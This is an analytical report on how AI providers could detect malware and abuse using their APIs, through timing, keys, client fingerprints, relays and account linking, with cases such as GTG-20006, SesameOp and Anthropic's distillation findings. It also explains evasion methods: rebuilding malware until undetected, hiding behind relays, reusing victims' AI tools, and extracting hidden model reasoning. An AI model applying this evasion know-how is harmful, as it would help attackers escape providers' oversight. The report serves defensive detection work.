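Not all automated abuse follows a timer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group that the company calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard. Its targets were mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until no product detected it. Victims' machines then downloaded the new version from disposable servers.

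GTG-20006's calls to Claude almost certainly came from the operators' side. The group's workflows ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the operators stepped in mainly to refine its instructions. Anthropic doesn't say where the calls originated, but it describes none of the group's malware as querying a model from a victim's machine. The group therefore automated the same kind of work as PROMPTFLUX without producing runtime LLM malware. Anthropic disrupted the activity but doesn't say in its account how long the loop ran or what first exposed it, so the case is not evidence that timing can catch such a group.

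A test for regular intervals would probably have missed the rebuilds, since their timing depended on when security products began detecting the malware. ReversingLabs, a malware analysis company, received five builds of the group's stager (a small program that fetches the main malware) within 25 days, or about one every six days. It can't tell whether AI produced them. Each build may have taken many calls to the model, and other builds may never have reached the company. In the provider's log, this rebuilding might appear as bursts of calls separated by quiet days.

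In principle, a provider could compare the start of each burst of calls with the time a security product began detecting a particular piece of malware. Several close matches would be hard to explain innocently, but the provider would need detection times from security companies and some reason to examine that account. Repeatedly revising code until it passes a check is ordinary by itself. A coding agent often starts when a software test fails, then edits the code and reruns the test until it passes. A legitimate company may also rebuild its installer several times because an antivirus product has wrongly flagged it.

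### Unchanging requests and calls at night

Timing is more informative when the provider also considers what the calls are for. Developers usually revise their prompts, add features and move to newer models. Malware authors can't easily update copies already on victims' machines, so those copies may send the same request to the same model for as long as they survive. An API key used for the same task for months, with no sign of development, deserves slightly more suspicion than one whose use changes.

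However, many small scripts never change once they work, and fixed output is common too. Anthropic describes a program in Bangladesh that requested invented news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which would be about 100 such batches. A newsroom that uses a model to draft its daily bulletin could run an equally rigid program, and a provider could tell which of the two was inventing news only by reading the text.

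Always-on agents, programs in which a model runs continuously or at intervals with nobody present, have weakened this signal further. An agent that monitors an inbox might run every half hour, send the model the same standing instruction, and usually find nothing to do. As such agents have spread since 2025, months of nearly identical requests have become a normal pattern of API use.

Calls at times when no user could be active have lost even more of their value as evidence. They were never strong evidence on their own, because legitimate software ran overnight jobs before language models existed. They meant more when the requests seemed to come from an application that a person was using. For example, PROMPTSPY's prompt describes an assistant that operates a phone, and it would be a little odd for someone to use one at four every morning. But companies test apps on phones overnight, and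 developers now leave coding agents running overnight. Attackers also run agents unattended. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose search for software flaws continued while its members were away, and which ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from websites.

Legitimate applications now also commonly send requests faster than a person could. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. At the peak of the attack, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2025), the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. mbgsec (2025), a security blog, reproduces a timeline in which Claude worked for one to four hours at a stretch and the human operator for two to ten minutes. A developer who starts several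 coding agents and checks on them a few hours later can produce much the same pattern.

### Refusals and growth

A provider can learn more from a refusal than from the hour of the call. A model has little reason to refuse a routine task like a sales report, so a scheduled program that is regularly refused is already unusual. The caller's next request can add to the evidence. A person tends to reword the request after a refusal, as the operators of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia did when Claude objected to their wording. Simple malware has only the prompt its author gave it, so if it tries again, it sends the same words, perhaps at the next scheduled hour and from every infected machine.

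Ordinary software can also get stuck resending a refused request, because a program that expects JSON may treat the refusal as a formatting error and try again. Rewording a refused request no longer shows that a person is at the keyboard, since an AI agent can do it without help.

A series of requests can be revealing even when most are refused. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign. Safety researchers also try thousands of variations to see which ones get through, but they have less reason to repeat a successful one at scale for weeks.

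Of the timing signals, growth in the number of machines calling the API has probably lost the least usefulness as AI agents have spread. Suppose an attacker sends out a wave of phishing emails. Within hours, new addresses on unrelated networks start calling the API, each with the same first request. Some stop calling over the following days as antivirus products remove the malware, and the next wave of emails brings another jump in new addresses. A legitimate business grows as it finds customers. The provider can't see its sales, but a company that expects a busy launch will often ask for a higher usage limit beforehand.

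Usage can also jump for innocent reasons. A free app can become popular overnight, and an automatic update can switch on an AI feature on thousands of computers at once. Agents have made the volume of calls a poor measure of growth, since one customer can start a hundred of them in an afternoon without gaining any users. But those agents normally run on machines the customer owns or rents, so they don't explain why one key is suddenly in use on hundreds of unrelated home and office networks.

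## What do API keys, client software and location show?

When one key is suddenly used from hundreds of unrelated networks, the provider may be able to find out why from its account records. How much they help depends on whose key the malware uses. Some attackers open their own account. Others put another customer's stolen key in the malware, or have the malware use a key or an AI tool it finds on the victim's machine.

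### An account the attacker opened

An account's age is easy to check but is weak evidence by itself. An attacker who expects a ban will probably use a new account, but students, start-ups and people trying out a model also have new accounts. An attacker can also open an account months before using it.

Payment details are more useful because they can connect accounts. If a provider bans an account for running malware and a new customer registers the next day with the same card, the provider has good reason to review the new account. The shared card may have an innocent explanation, such as an agency that pays for several clients' accounts, but that is fairly easy to check.

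Identity checks at registration stop fewer attackers than providers might hope. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a China-linked group it calls UNC6201 try to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script reportedly handles the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message codes. A provider could look for accounts that upgrade and cancel within minutes, though some ordinary customers also cancel a trial immediately so they don't forget to do it later.

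The spread of a key across networks is usually more informative. A provider can look up which network operator holds a public internet address, and whether that operator sells home broadband, runs a mobile network or rents out servers in a data centre. Most business applications call the model from the company's own servers, so their keys appear at a few data-centre addresses however many customers the company has. Malware calls the model from its victims' computers, so a key inside malware on 500 laptops might appear within a week on dozens of broadband networks in ten countries, along with a few office and school networks.

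A desktop or phone app with a built-in key produces the same pattern. Providers advise against this design because anyone who downloads the app can extract the key, but it lets the developer avoid paying for a server. A provider that looks only at addresses can't distinguish ten thousand people using a recipe app from ten thousand infected phones. Developers who build apps this way are often hobbyists, so the account may also be new. The provider can ask the customer which app it is, then download the app and compare its prompts with the ones arriving on the key. An attacker can also name an app, but that app's prompts would have to match the ones the provider receives.

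Malware may keep working after a provider disables its API key. PROMPTSPY's operators can send infected phones a new Gemini key through the C2 channel without reinstalling the malware, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. If most of the same IP addresses send the same prompt the next day under a key from a different account, that links the two accounts even if they share no payment details. Legitimate companies also replace their keys regularly, but the new key normally belongs to the same account as the old one. The provider has to compare the addresses quickly, because home connections change addresses and mobile operators put many customers behind one address.

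### A stolen key in a new place

An attacker who steals an API key gets the good record of a real customer. The account may be years old and the bills paid on time, so its age and payment history don't reveal the theft. But the provider can compare the new calls with the customer's past ones. If a German maker of dental software has called from two IP addresses in Frankfurt for a year and its key then appears on home connections in Brazil and Vietnam, the key may have been stolen.

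Banks and email services look for "impossible travel", such as a customer logging in from London and, half an hour later, from São Paulo, about 9,500 kilometres away. This test works poorly for API keys, because a company can use the same key on servers in both cities at once.

Checking whether traffic from the old location continues is more useful. When an employee flies from London to Brazil, her laptop stops making calls from London. When a company moves to another data centre, calls from the old one taper off. After a key is stolen, the owner's application carries on as before while the thief's calls begin somewhere else. A company that opens a second office also adds a location while keeping the first, so the provider still has to compare the requests and client software at the two locations.

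Some legitimate customers often appear to change location. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through the VPN company's servers, so the user can appear to be in Norway in the morning and Canada in the afternoon. Cloud functions, small programs that a cloud company starts on whichever machine is free, may call from a new address on almost every run. Cloud companies publish their address ranges, so an AI provider can treat a whole range as one location. Home connections are harder to group this way.

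Attackers can also obtain IP addresses in the right country. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to help build a tool for managing a chain of relay devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the tool lists mobile Wi-Fi devices and routers, which suggests that APT27 wanted to hide behind home addresses. x47.c, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator), can route its operator's traffic through victims' Windows machines. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) reports that x47.c also has xAI's Grok model choose from a fixed set of actions to keep the malware on the machine, which makes it runtime LLM malware. Traffic from an unexpected country is therefore some evidence of theft, but seeing the expected country does little to show that the traffic is legitimate.

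A sharp rise in spending can also expose a theft, although not always quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they used $600,000 worth of credits and that nobody noticed for weeks. Large and uneven bills are normal for an organisation that tests models, which may have helped to hide the theft. Runtime LLM malware can cost far less, and PROMPTSTEAL's two short prompts per victim would hardly show on a mid-sized company's bill.

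### What the client fingerprint adds

Many providers offer official libraries so that developers don't have to write the connection code themselves. These libraries often add their version, the programming language and the operating system to the client name in the headers. Malware can copy these details as easily as the name.

The start of the encrypted connection is harder to imitate by accident. Before encryption begins, the caller's software sends a message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The contents depend mostly on the networking library, and few programmers change its settings. JA3, a method that engineers at Salesforce published in 2017, takes five fields from this message: the protocol version, the encryption methods, the extensions (optional features), the elliptic curves and the curve formats. It joins them in the order they arrive and computes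 a hash, so two programs with the same library and settings normally produce the same hash.

In 2023 Google's Chrome browser began to shuffle its extensions for each connection, so the same browser produced a different JA3 code almost every time. JA4, which the company FoxIO published that year, sorts the lists of encryption methods and extensions before hashing them. The first part of a JA4 fingerprint is readable. For example, t13d1516h2 describes a connection over TCP (the usual transport protocol) with version 1.3 of the encryption protocol, a domain name, 15 encryption methods, 16 extensions and the HTTP/2 web protocol. Two short hashes follow, one for the encryption methods and one for the extensions and signature methods.

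A provider can use the fingerprint to find callers that misrepresent themselves. If the headers name an official Python library but the handshake is typical of a program written in the Go language, one of the two is misleading. Legitimate office traffic can show the same kind of mismatch, because many companies decrypt their employees' web traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The headers then come from the employee's program and the handshake from the inspection product.

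Malware that uses a standard library has the same JA4 fingerprint as legitimate software that uses that library. If 30 of every 100 malicious keys and 30 of every 100 legitimate ones are used with the same fingerprint, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the fingerprint doesn't help the provider tell them apart. A list of known malware fingerprints is useful only when the malware's author chose an unusual library or wrote the networking code from scratch.

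Comparing the fingerprint with the account's own history is often better. If the dental company's key has always been used with one JavaScript application, a sudden series of calls from a Go program deserves attention, even if Go programs are common elsewhere. Such a change can be legitimate, because developers rewrite their applications and some apps ask each user to supply an API key. When someone installs a writing app of this kind and enters an old key, the key's traffic can switch to a new client, prompt template and perhaps model within an hour.

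### The victim's own key and tools

NIK C2 is a remote-control framework for Windows that the research group Cisco Talos found in October 2026. Its operator can steal passwords, record keystrokes and have an OpenAI model analyse the results. The operator sends a prompt to the malware, which builds the API request on the victim's computer, waits up to 60 seconds for the answer and passes it back (Raghuprasad, 2026, *NIK C2*). The request therefore reaches OpenAI from the victim's IP address. Talos found a live server for NIK C2 and concluded with moderate confidence that the framework is more than a proof of concept.

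The operator of the NIK C2 malware can supply an API key with the prompt. If the operator doesn't, the malware looks for one in OPENAI_API_KEY, a setting where developers commonly store the key for their own programs. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reports that Talos considers this fallback deliberate. OpenAI would then charge the victim, and its logs would show the victim's key. An operator who supplies the same key for many victims can't hide behind the victims' keys in this way, and the shared key appears on many unrelated networks.

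Talos thinks the fallback leaves no trace attributable to the attacker. This is probably right about the attacker's identity but too pessimistic about detecting the abuse. The malware is written in Go, so its handshake may differ from that of the victim's usual software. Its prompts may also contain a stranger's passwords and keystrokes, which few customers would normally submit. The handshake is the weaker clue, since someone with an API key on their computer may well write or run Go programs too.

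With QUIETVAULT, even the client fingerprint is genuine, because the malware works through the victim's own AI command-line tool, as Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes. Attackers used the same technique when they compromised Nx, a software build tool. Their malware looked for a command-line client for Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q and ran its prompt in the one it found. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* reports that the AI part often failed because the models responded inconsistently to the prompts. Identity signals would hardly have helped the providers here. But when malware spreads in a popular package, many unconnected customers start sending the same new prompt at about the same time, and a search for templates could find that. A new plug-in for a coding agent can produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to read the prompt to tell whether it is malicious.

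| Signal | Attacker's own account | Stolen key on other machines | Victim's own key or tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age and payment | Possibly new, possibly linked to banned accounts | The real customer's | The real customer's |
| Networks | Many unrelated ones if the malware spreads | New ones alongside the owner's | The usual one |
| Country | No long history for comparison | Often new | Unchanged |
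| Client fingerprint | No long history for comparison | Often different from the owner's | May differ with NIK C2, the same with QUIETVAULT |

### Where stolen access comes from

LLMjacking is the use of a stolen API key or an exposed model server at the owner's expense. The security company Sysdig dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024, when thieves stole cloud credentials and checked which language models they could reach with them. Techzine reports that honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) run by Pillar Security received 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 from a campaign that found exposed AI servers, tested them and sold access to them. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys and is sold on criminal forums.

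*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 decoy model servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 IP addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked what the servers offered, for example by listing the available models, and only about 6 percent of the addresses requested generated text. Decoy servers are not commercial APIs, but a thief with a list of API keys also needs to find out which ones work. A provider could therefore look for an address that tries dozens of unconnected customers' keys in an hour, many of them already disabled. This check would also flag security firms that test whether leaked keys still work.

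In October 2026 Symantec described an AI agent caught with a honeypot. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), the agent looked for exposed AI servers and used their models to plan and direct attacks, for up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Its operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, including definitions of about 74 tools. The decoy didn't run any of the tools, so the case shows what the agent was built to do but not how well it worked. The agent resembles exploit_agent more than PROMPTSTEAL because it uses hijacked models to direct attacks on other machines.

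The agent's targets included AI gateways, which are servers through which a company sends requests to several model providers so that staff and applications don't each need a provider's key. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, explains that most AI tools accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so one scanner can find them all. If the agent hijacks a gateway, the provider receives its requests from the company's usual server, with the company's key and the gateway's normal client fingerprint. The attackers sent a second request to the honeypot from a different address a day later, but only the gateway's owner would see such a change. The provider would have to notice the content of the requests, such as the agent's rule that the model must never refuse to read files containing passwords.

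Microsoft (2026) described attacks in August on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. The attackers exploited software flaws to run commands on a gateway and read the providers' keys from the running program's memory settings. They then used the gateway's own database login to copy its records, which could include more provider keys and virtual keys. The gateway issues each virtual key to one team or application, and the key works only on that gateway. A thief can use a stolen provider key from anywhere, and the provider may then notice a new address or client, but calls made with a stolen virtual key have to go through the gateway, where they look like the company's own.

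In another attack that Microsoft investigated, the attackers altered RAGFlow, a system for searching documents with a language model, so that it copied each new provider key as someone entered it. A customer who replaced a stolen key there would have exposed the replacement too. If a replacement key shows signs of theft within days, this suggests to the provider that the customer's system is still leaking keys.

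Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded other attackers using the ARTEX tool to hunt for keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, a system for building AI applications. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, and Google Threat Intelligence Group expected that this could leak many organisations' AI keys. After such an incident, a provider could look more closely at accounts whose headers show the affected software, because a new location is more suspicious when the key has probably leaked.

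### API relays

An API relay hides much of the evidence described so far. Suppose 500 infected machines call the API through a relay that spreads their requests across 50 accounts. The provider sees one address instead of 500, and the relay's client fingerprint instead of the malware's. Each account carries about a fiftieth of the malware's calls, mixed with requests from the relay's other customers.

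Relay software is easy to get. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the China-linked group UNC5673 using a public program, Claude-Relay-Service, to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Some relays are businesses. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, Google has found operators it calls "LLM Mixers", who pool stolen access they buy or receive from other criminals, measure each subscriber's use and hide where the requests come from. That article is based on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which describes underground markets for stolen credentials.

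The same investigation found thieves creating new credentials inside their victims' accounts. One group tried to generate more API keys and turn on AI services that the victim had not enabled. Another repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts (logins for programs) to get around usage limits. A cloud company that hosts models can see these changes before it sees any prompt. Automated deployment systems also create short-lived credentials for security, so a stronger sign of theft is a customer who has never done this suddenly creating many while enabling expensive models. One actor installed a backdoor that queried a language model to work out how to carry out its instructions, so stolen access and runtime LLM malware can occur in the same intrusion.

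In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group advised providers to build signals from the network infrastructure of API relays, and said such data already helps its own disruption work. It did not explain how to do this. A provider could run the public relay programs itself and record their headers, handshakes and behavior. It could then search its logs for addresses with the same traits and list the accounts that use each one. Newly registered accounts that appear at a known relay's address would deserve scrutiny from their first call.

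Companies run some of the same programs as relays for ordinary reasons, so the software's fingerprint is not enough to identify a relay. A company's gateway normally presents keys that belong to that company, while a relay presents keys from accounts with unrelated owners, countries and payment details. Commercial routing services that accept their customers' own keys also present keys from unrelated accounts, but they have a name and a business address, and a provider can keep a list of them.

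Even when a provider has identified a relay, it may not be able to tell which requests came from malware, because some of the relay's customers may only want a cheaper subscription. The provider can close the relay's accounts for breaking its terms, but the IP addresses will not show how many machines are infected or where they are.

### How Anthropic connected 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the fullest published account of how a provider found coordinated abuse of its API. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

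The companies bought access from proxy services, which relay API requests on a very large scale. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. It spread its accounts across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Anthropic linked the accounts in the DeepSeek campaign through shared payment methods and identical patterns of requests sent at coordinated times, apparently to divide the load. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the coordination harder to see, but data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax's campaign from request data and infrastructure, then compared its timing with the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected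 this campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic says it is highly confident about all three companies it accused, which are also its competitors. It has not published how many legitimate accounts its systems flagged, so the case shows that a provider can connect thousands of accounts but doesn't show how often it makes mistakes.

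A provider could connect two malware accounts just as well by shared payment details, a shared server address or the same odd combination of headers, however few calls each account makes. Payment details only connect accounts that the attackers opened themselves, though. Keys stolen from 50 companies have 50 unrelated payment records, so the provider would have to connect them through the relay that uses them or through the prompts.

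The content patterns that revealed the copying depend much more on volume. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If PROMPTSTEAL sends each of its two prompts once per victim, it would need about 335 victims per API key to reach that number. Malware operators also have no reason to focus their prompts on what a rival AI company would want to learn, or to switch to a new model on the day of its release.

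Fifty accounts that start, pause and stop together are suspicious even at a few calls an hour. But the provider needs to see enough calls to rule out coincidence, and companies with many accounts also run synchronised jobs.

Other companies also confirmed to Anthropic that they had seen the same actors, and Anthropic now shares technical indicators with AI labs and cloud providers. Sharing indicators applies to malware better than most of Anthropic's other methods do. A relay that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts uses the same servers for all three, so a relay address found by one provider can help the others, even if each has received only a few of the malware's calls.

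## How have such accounts been found in practice?

A provider can find a malicious account in two ways. It may detect odd traffic through its own monitoring, then investigate the requests without ever obtaining the program that sent them. Or someone may first find the malware, on a victim's computer or in a collection of suspicious files, and the provider then traces the API key inside it to an account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists sources of both kinds: the company's detection tools and enforcement team, as well as intelligence partners and public material. In the cases of runtime LLM malware where public reports make the order of events clear, the malware was found before the account.

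### From a sample to an account

Once a provider has a copy of the malware, it can do much of the investigation by looking up records. The API key in the malware identifies an account, along with its payment details and any other keys. The log for that key lists the addresses that have used it, most of which probably belong to infected machines or to analysts running the sample. The provider can also search for prompts similar to the one in the malware to find more accounts. A provider that starts from odd traffic still has to work out whether malware sent it.

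Google found the PROMPTFLUX malware in early June 2025 on VirusTotal, its service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products and lets researchers search them. The Register, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes Steve Miller of Google Threat Intelligence Group as saying that the attacker appeared to be testing how many products detected the malware. Google then disabled the assets associated with the malware. According to Google, the samples also contained a mechanism that limited their calls to Gemini. They would therefore have left little traffic to notice.

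According to Splunk, PROMPTSTEAL became known when Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported phishing emails that carried it as an attachment. Its decoy generates images through Hugging Face while a separate part of the program requests commands, so Hugging Face would have received both kinds of request from the same machine. There seems to be no public account of what Hugging Face did about the API keys the malware used.

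ESET, which has no access to Gemini's logs, discovered PROMPTSPY. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* dates the identification of HONESTCUE to September 2025, but it is unclear whether the samples or the calls to Gemini attracted attention first. Google is unusual because it runs the model and also investigates break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on Mandiant's cases, Gemini and its own research, and a finding may well have come from a combination of these.

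Cisco Talos found NIK C2 through the malware, and Mascellino mentions no action by OpenAI. Tracing the account would be harder here, because a copy of the program may contain neither a key nor a prompt. QUIETVAULT uses the victim's own AI tools, so there is no attacker's key to trace.

Evidence from outside the provider can also identify an account when nobody has a malware sample that calls a model. OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups described by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one case, the email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects another set of banned accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who were using ChatGPT to help develop malware and had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

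Monitoring may find malware even though no published case began with traffic. A provider that bans an account because of its prompts may never learn that malware sent them, and would then count the case as an ordinary ban. Security companies start with the malware and have good commercial reasons to publish what they find.

### A year of files on VirusTotal

Malware that calls an LLM at runtime usually has to carry an API key and a prompt, and researchers can search for both. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how they did this at SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm.

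Most of an API key is random, but many providers include a fixed part. OpenAI's keys contain the company's name in Base64, which is eight characters long. A particular run of eight characters appears by chance about once in 280 trillion positions in random Base64 text, so a file that contains this one almost certainly has something to do with an OpenAI key. The researchers wrote search rules for the major providers' key formats in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. They ran the rules over a year of files on VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 different keys.

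Most of these samples were harmless. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* explains that developers had left a key in their software by mistake. A provider that disabled every account on such a list would mainly cut off careless customers. It would still have reason to warn them, because thieves run the same kind of search, and the keys may later end up in malware. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and passwords with a public tool.

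The SentinelLABS researchers narrowed the results by looking at samples with several keys, since malware authors may include spares in case a provider revokes one. This is a useful clue, though an application that lets its user choose between providers may also contain more than one key. The researchers also searched for embedded prompts and had a small language model score them for malicious intent.

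These searches led to MalTerminal, a Python program packaged as a Windows executable. Its operator chooses between ransomware and a reverse shell (a connection that lets an attacker control the machine), and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes the code. The program calls an OpenAI address that the company deprecated in November 2023, according to the researchers' account in The Hacker News (2025). This suggests someone wrote it before then, which would make it the earliest known malware of its kind. The date isn't certain, because a later programmer could have copied an old example.

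There is no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal against a victim. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the researchers also found related scripts, including FalconShield, a scanner that uses a GPT model to check whether code is malicious. An author who works on both attack and defence could easily be a security tester. The other finds were just as mixed, and included an agent for tracking people down, an assistant for penetration testers, and a tool that operates a phone by analysing its screen, much as PROMPTSPY does.

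The summary by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro doesn't give the number of malicious samples among the 7,000, so the precision of the key search is unknown. The method also misses malware that nobody uploads, and malware that encrypts its key or fetches it from a C2 server. A provider could do more with the same list than the researchers could, because it knows which keys still work, when each was last active and from how many networks. If a key came from a suspicious file and was now in use on 500 home connections, the two facts together would be a much stronger lead than either alone.

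### SesameOp: commands left in an OpenAI account

Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes a break-in that Microsoft's incident responders began investigating in July 2025, when the intruders had already been in the network for several months. The intruders had tampered with utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers, to make them load malicious libraries and relay commands to hidden programs on internal web servers. The responders found the SesameOp backdoor by searching for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries.

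OpenAI's Assistants API let developers store an assistant on the company's servers, with a name, a description and instructions for the model, along with the messages of each conversation. The SesameOp backdoor used this storage to send and receive messages. It first read an OpenAI key from its configuration and requested a list of the account's vector stores, which are collections of documents that a model can search. If none had the infected computer's name, the backdoor created one that did. It then retrieved the list of assistants.

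Each assistant's description contained one of three words: SLEEP, Payload or Result. SLEEP meant the backdoor should wait for a time specified in a stored message. Payload meant a command was ready. The instructions field, where a developer would normally tell the model how to behave, held the identifiers of a conversation and a message. SesameOp fetched that message, deleted it and the assistant, then decrypted the command and ran it. It then posted the encrypted output as a new message and created an assistant with the description Result. The new assistant's name was the computer's name in Base64, so the attacker could tell which machine had sent the output.

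Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and an account that the attacker had probably used. The account had made only a limited number of API calls and had not used any of OpenAI's models. Microsoft doesn't say when the attacker opened the account, or whether SesameOp was active throughout the months the intruders were in the network.

OpenAI could have noticed several oddities in its records earlier. The account kept creating assistants that never generated a reply. Their instructions were pairs of identifiers rather than sentences, and their names decoded to the names of computers. Entropy, a measure of unpredictability, could also have distinguished the messages from ordinary text. Encrypted data in Base64 uses all 64 characters about equally often, so it has close to 6 bits of entropy per character, while ordinary English text has between 4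 and 5.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Developers who follow a tutorial leave unused assistants behind, and a cautious company may encrypt what it stores. All of the signs together in one account would be very hard to explain. But someone would have had to think of looking for them, because a misuse classifier checks what people ask a model to do, and here nobody asked a model for anything. There would also have been too few calls to set off a volume alarm.

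The SesameOp sample also contains the private key that decrypts incoming commands, so investigators could use it to read any commands still in the account. They could not read the results this way, because the backdoor encrypts them with a different key pair, and only the attacker has the private key.

Unlike OpenAI, an organisation targeted by malware can also see which program makes the call. Microsoft published a query that lists the programs on a company's computers that connect to OpenAI's API and the number of devices on which each does so. A browser or a coding tool on that list is normal, but a minor Visual Studio utility would be worth investigating.

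### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. The study excludes other accounts banned in the same period because they lacked enough detail about what the user was doing.

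The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 of them.

| Technique | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
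| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of this activity is preparation. An account in the top row may have produced malware that never contacts a model, like FunkSec, and Guru and colleagues don't count how many of the 560 accounts built malware that queries Claude from a victim's machine. About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, which attackers normally run on their own machines. The study is therefore good evidence about attackers who use an AI assistant, but much weaker evidence about malware that calls an LLM while it runs.

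The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. The score adds its three components instead of multiplying them, so an account that developed working malware gets a substantial score even if nobody has identified a victim. This suits a company that wants to catch malware before anyone uses it.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and the effect could be large. Suppose a provider finds 33 riskier accounts and 67 others in the first half of the year. In the second half, attackers behave exactly as before, but new detectors find twice as many of the riskier accounts. With 66 riskier accounts and 67 others, the riskier share has risen from 33 to about 50 percent. The researchers also point out that attackers searched for accounts inside networks more and built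 tools less. That supports their view that behaviour changed, but the evidence comes from the same banned accounts, so a change in detection could have affected it too.

Anthropic used the results to expand its classifiers and probes (usually small detectors that read a model's internal activity) to cover more of the techniques that go with high risk scores. It is also developing signals for attacks in which an agent carries out many steps by itself, because the riskiest accounts often didn't stand out in the number or type of techniques they used. On its most capable models, separate safeguards block prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. Security professionals whose work resembles an attack can apply to a verification programme. The study doesn't report how often any of these detectors succeeds or makes a mistake.

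### Why banned accounts can't supply an error rate

A provider can't calculate a false positive rate from a sample of banned accounts, because the calculation requires testing accounts known to be legitimate. Any legitimate accounts in the sample were banned by mistake, and the study counts them as attackers.

Of the 832 banned accounts, 64.7 percent used Claude to disguise files or information. The strength of this signal depends on how many legitimate accounts make similar requests, which can't be determined from the banned accounts alone. If 1 in 1,000 legitimate accounts does, such requests are about 650 times as common among the banned accounts and would be a very strong signal. If 1 in 5 does, they are only about 3 times as common.

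Collecting data from a local system is an even clearer example of the problem. A coding agent reads local files on almost every job, so a detector that looked only for this behavior would flag nearly every developer who uses one. The researchers could tell theft from ordinary work because they had investigated the whole account, but a detector has to decide before anyone has investigated.

The sample can't be used to estimate a detection rate either, because it leaves out the accounts that Anthropic never found. Suppose 1,000 accounts are malicious, a provider has banned the 100 most conspicuous, and a new detector recognises 90 of those 100. Its detection rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9 percent, if it misses all the others, to 99 percent, if it catches them all. Accounts used by runtime LLM malware could easily be missing from a sample like this, because an account with only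 a few bland requests, like HONESTCUE's, would hardly give investigators enough detail to include it.

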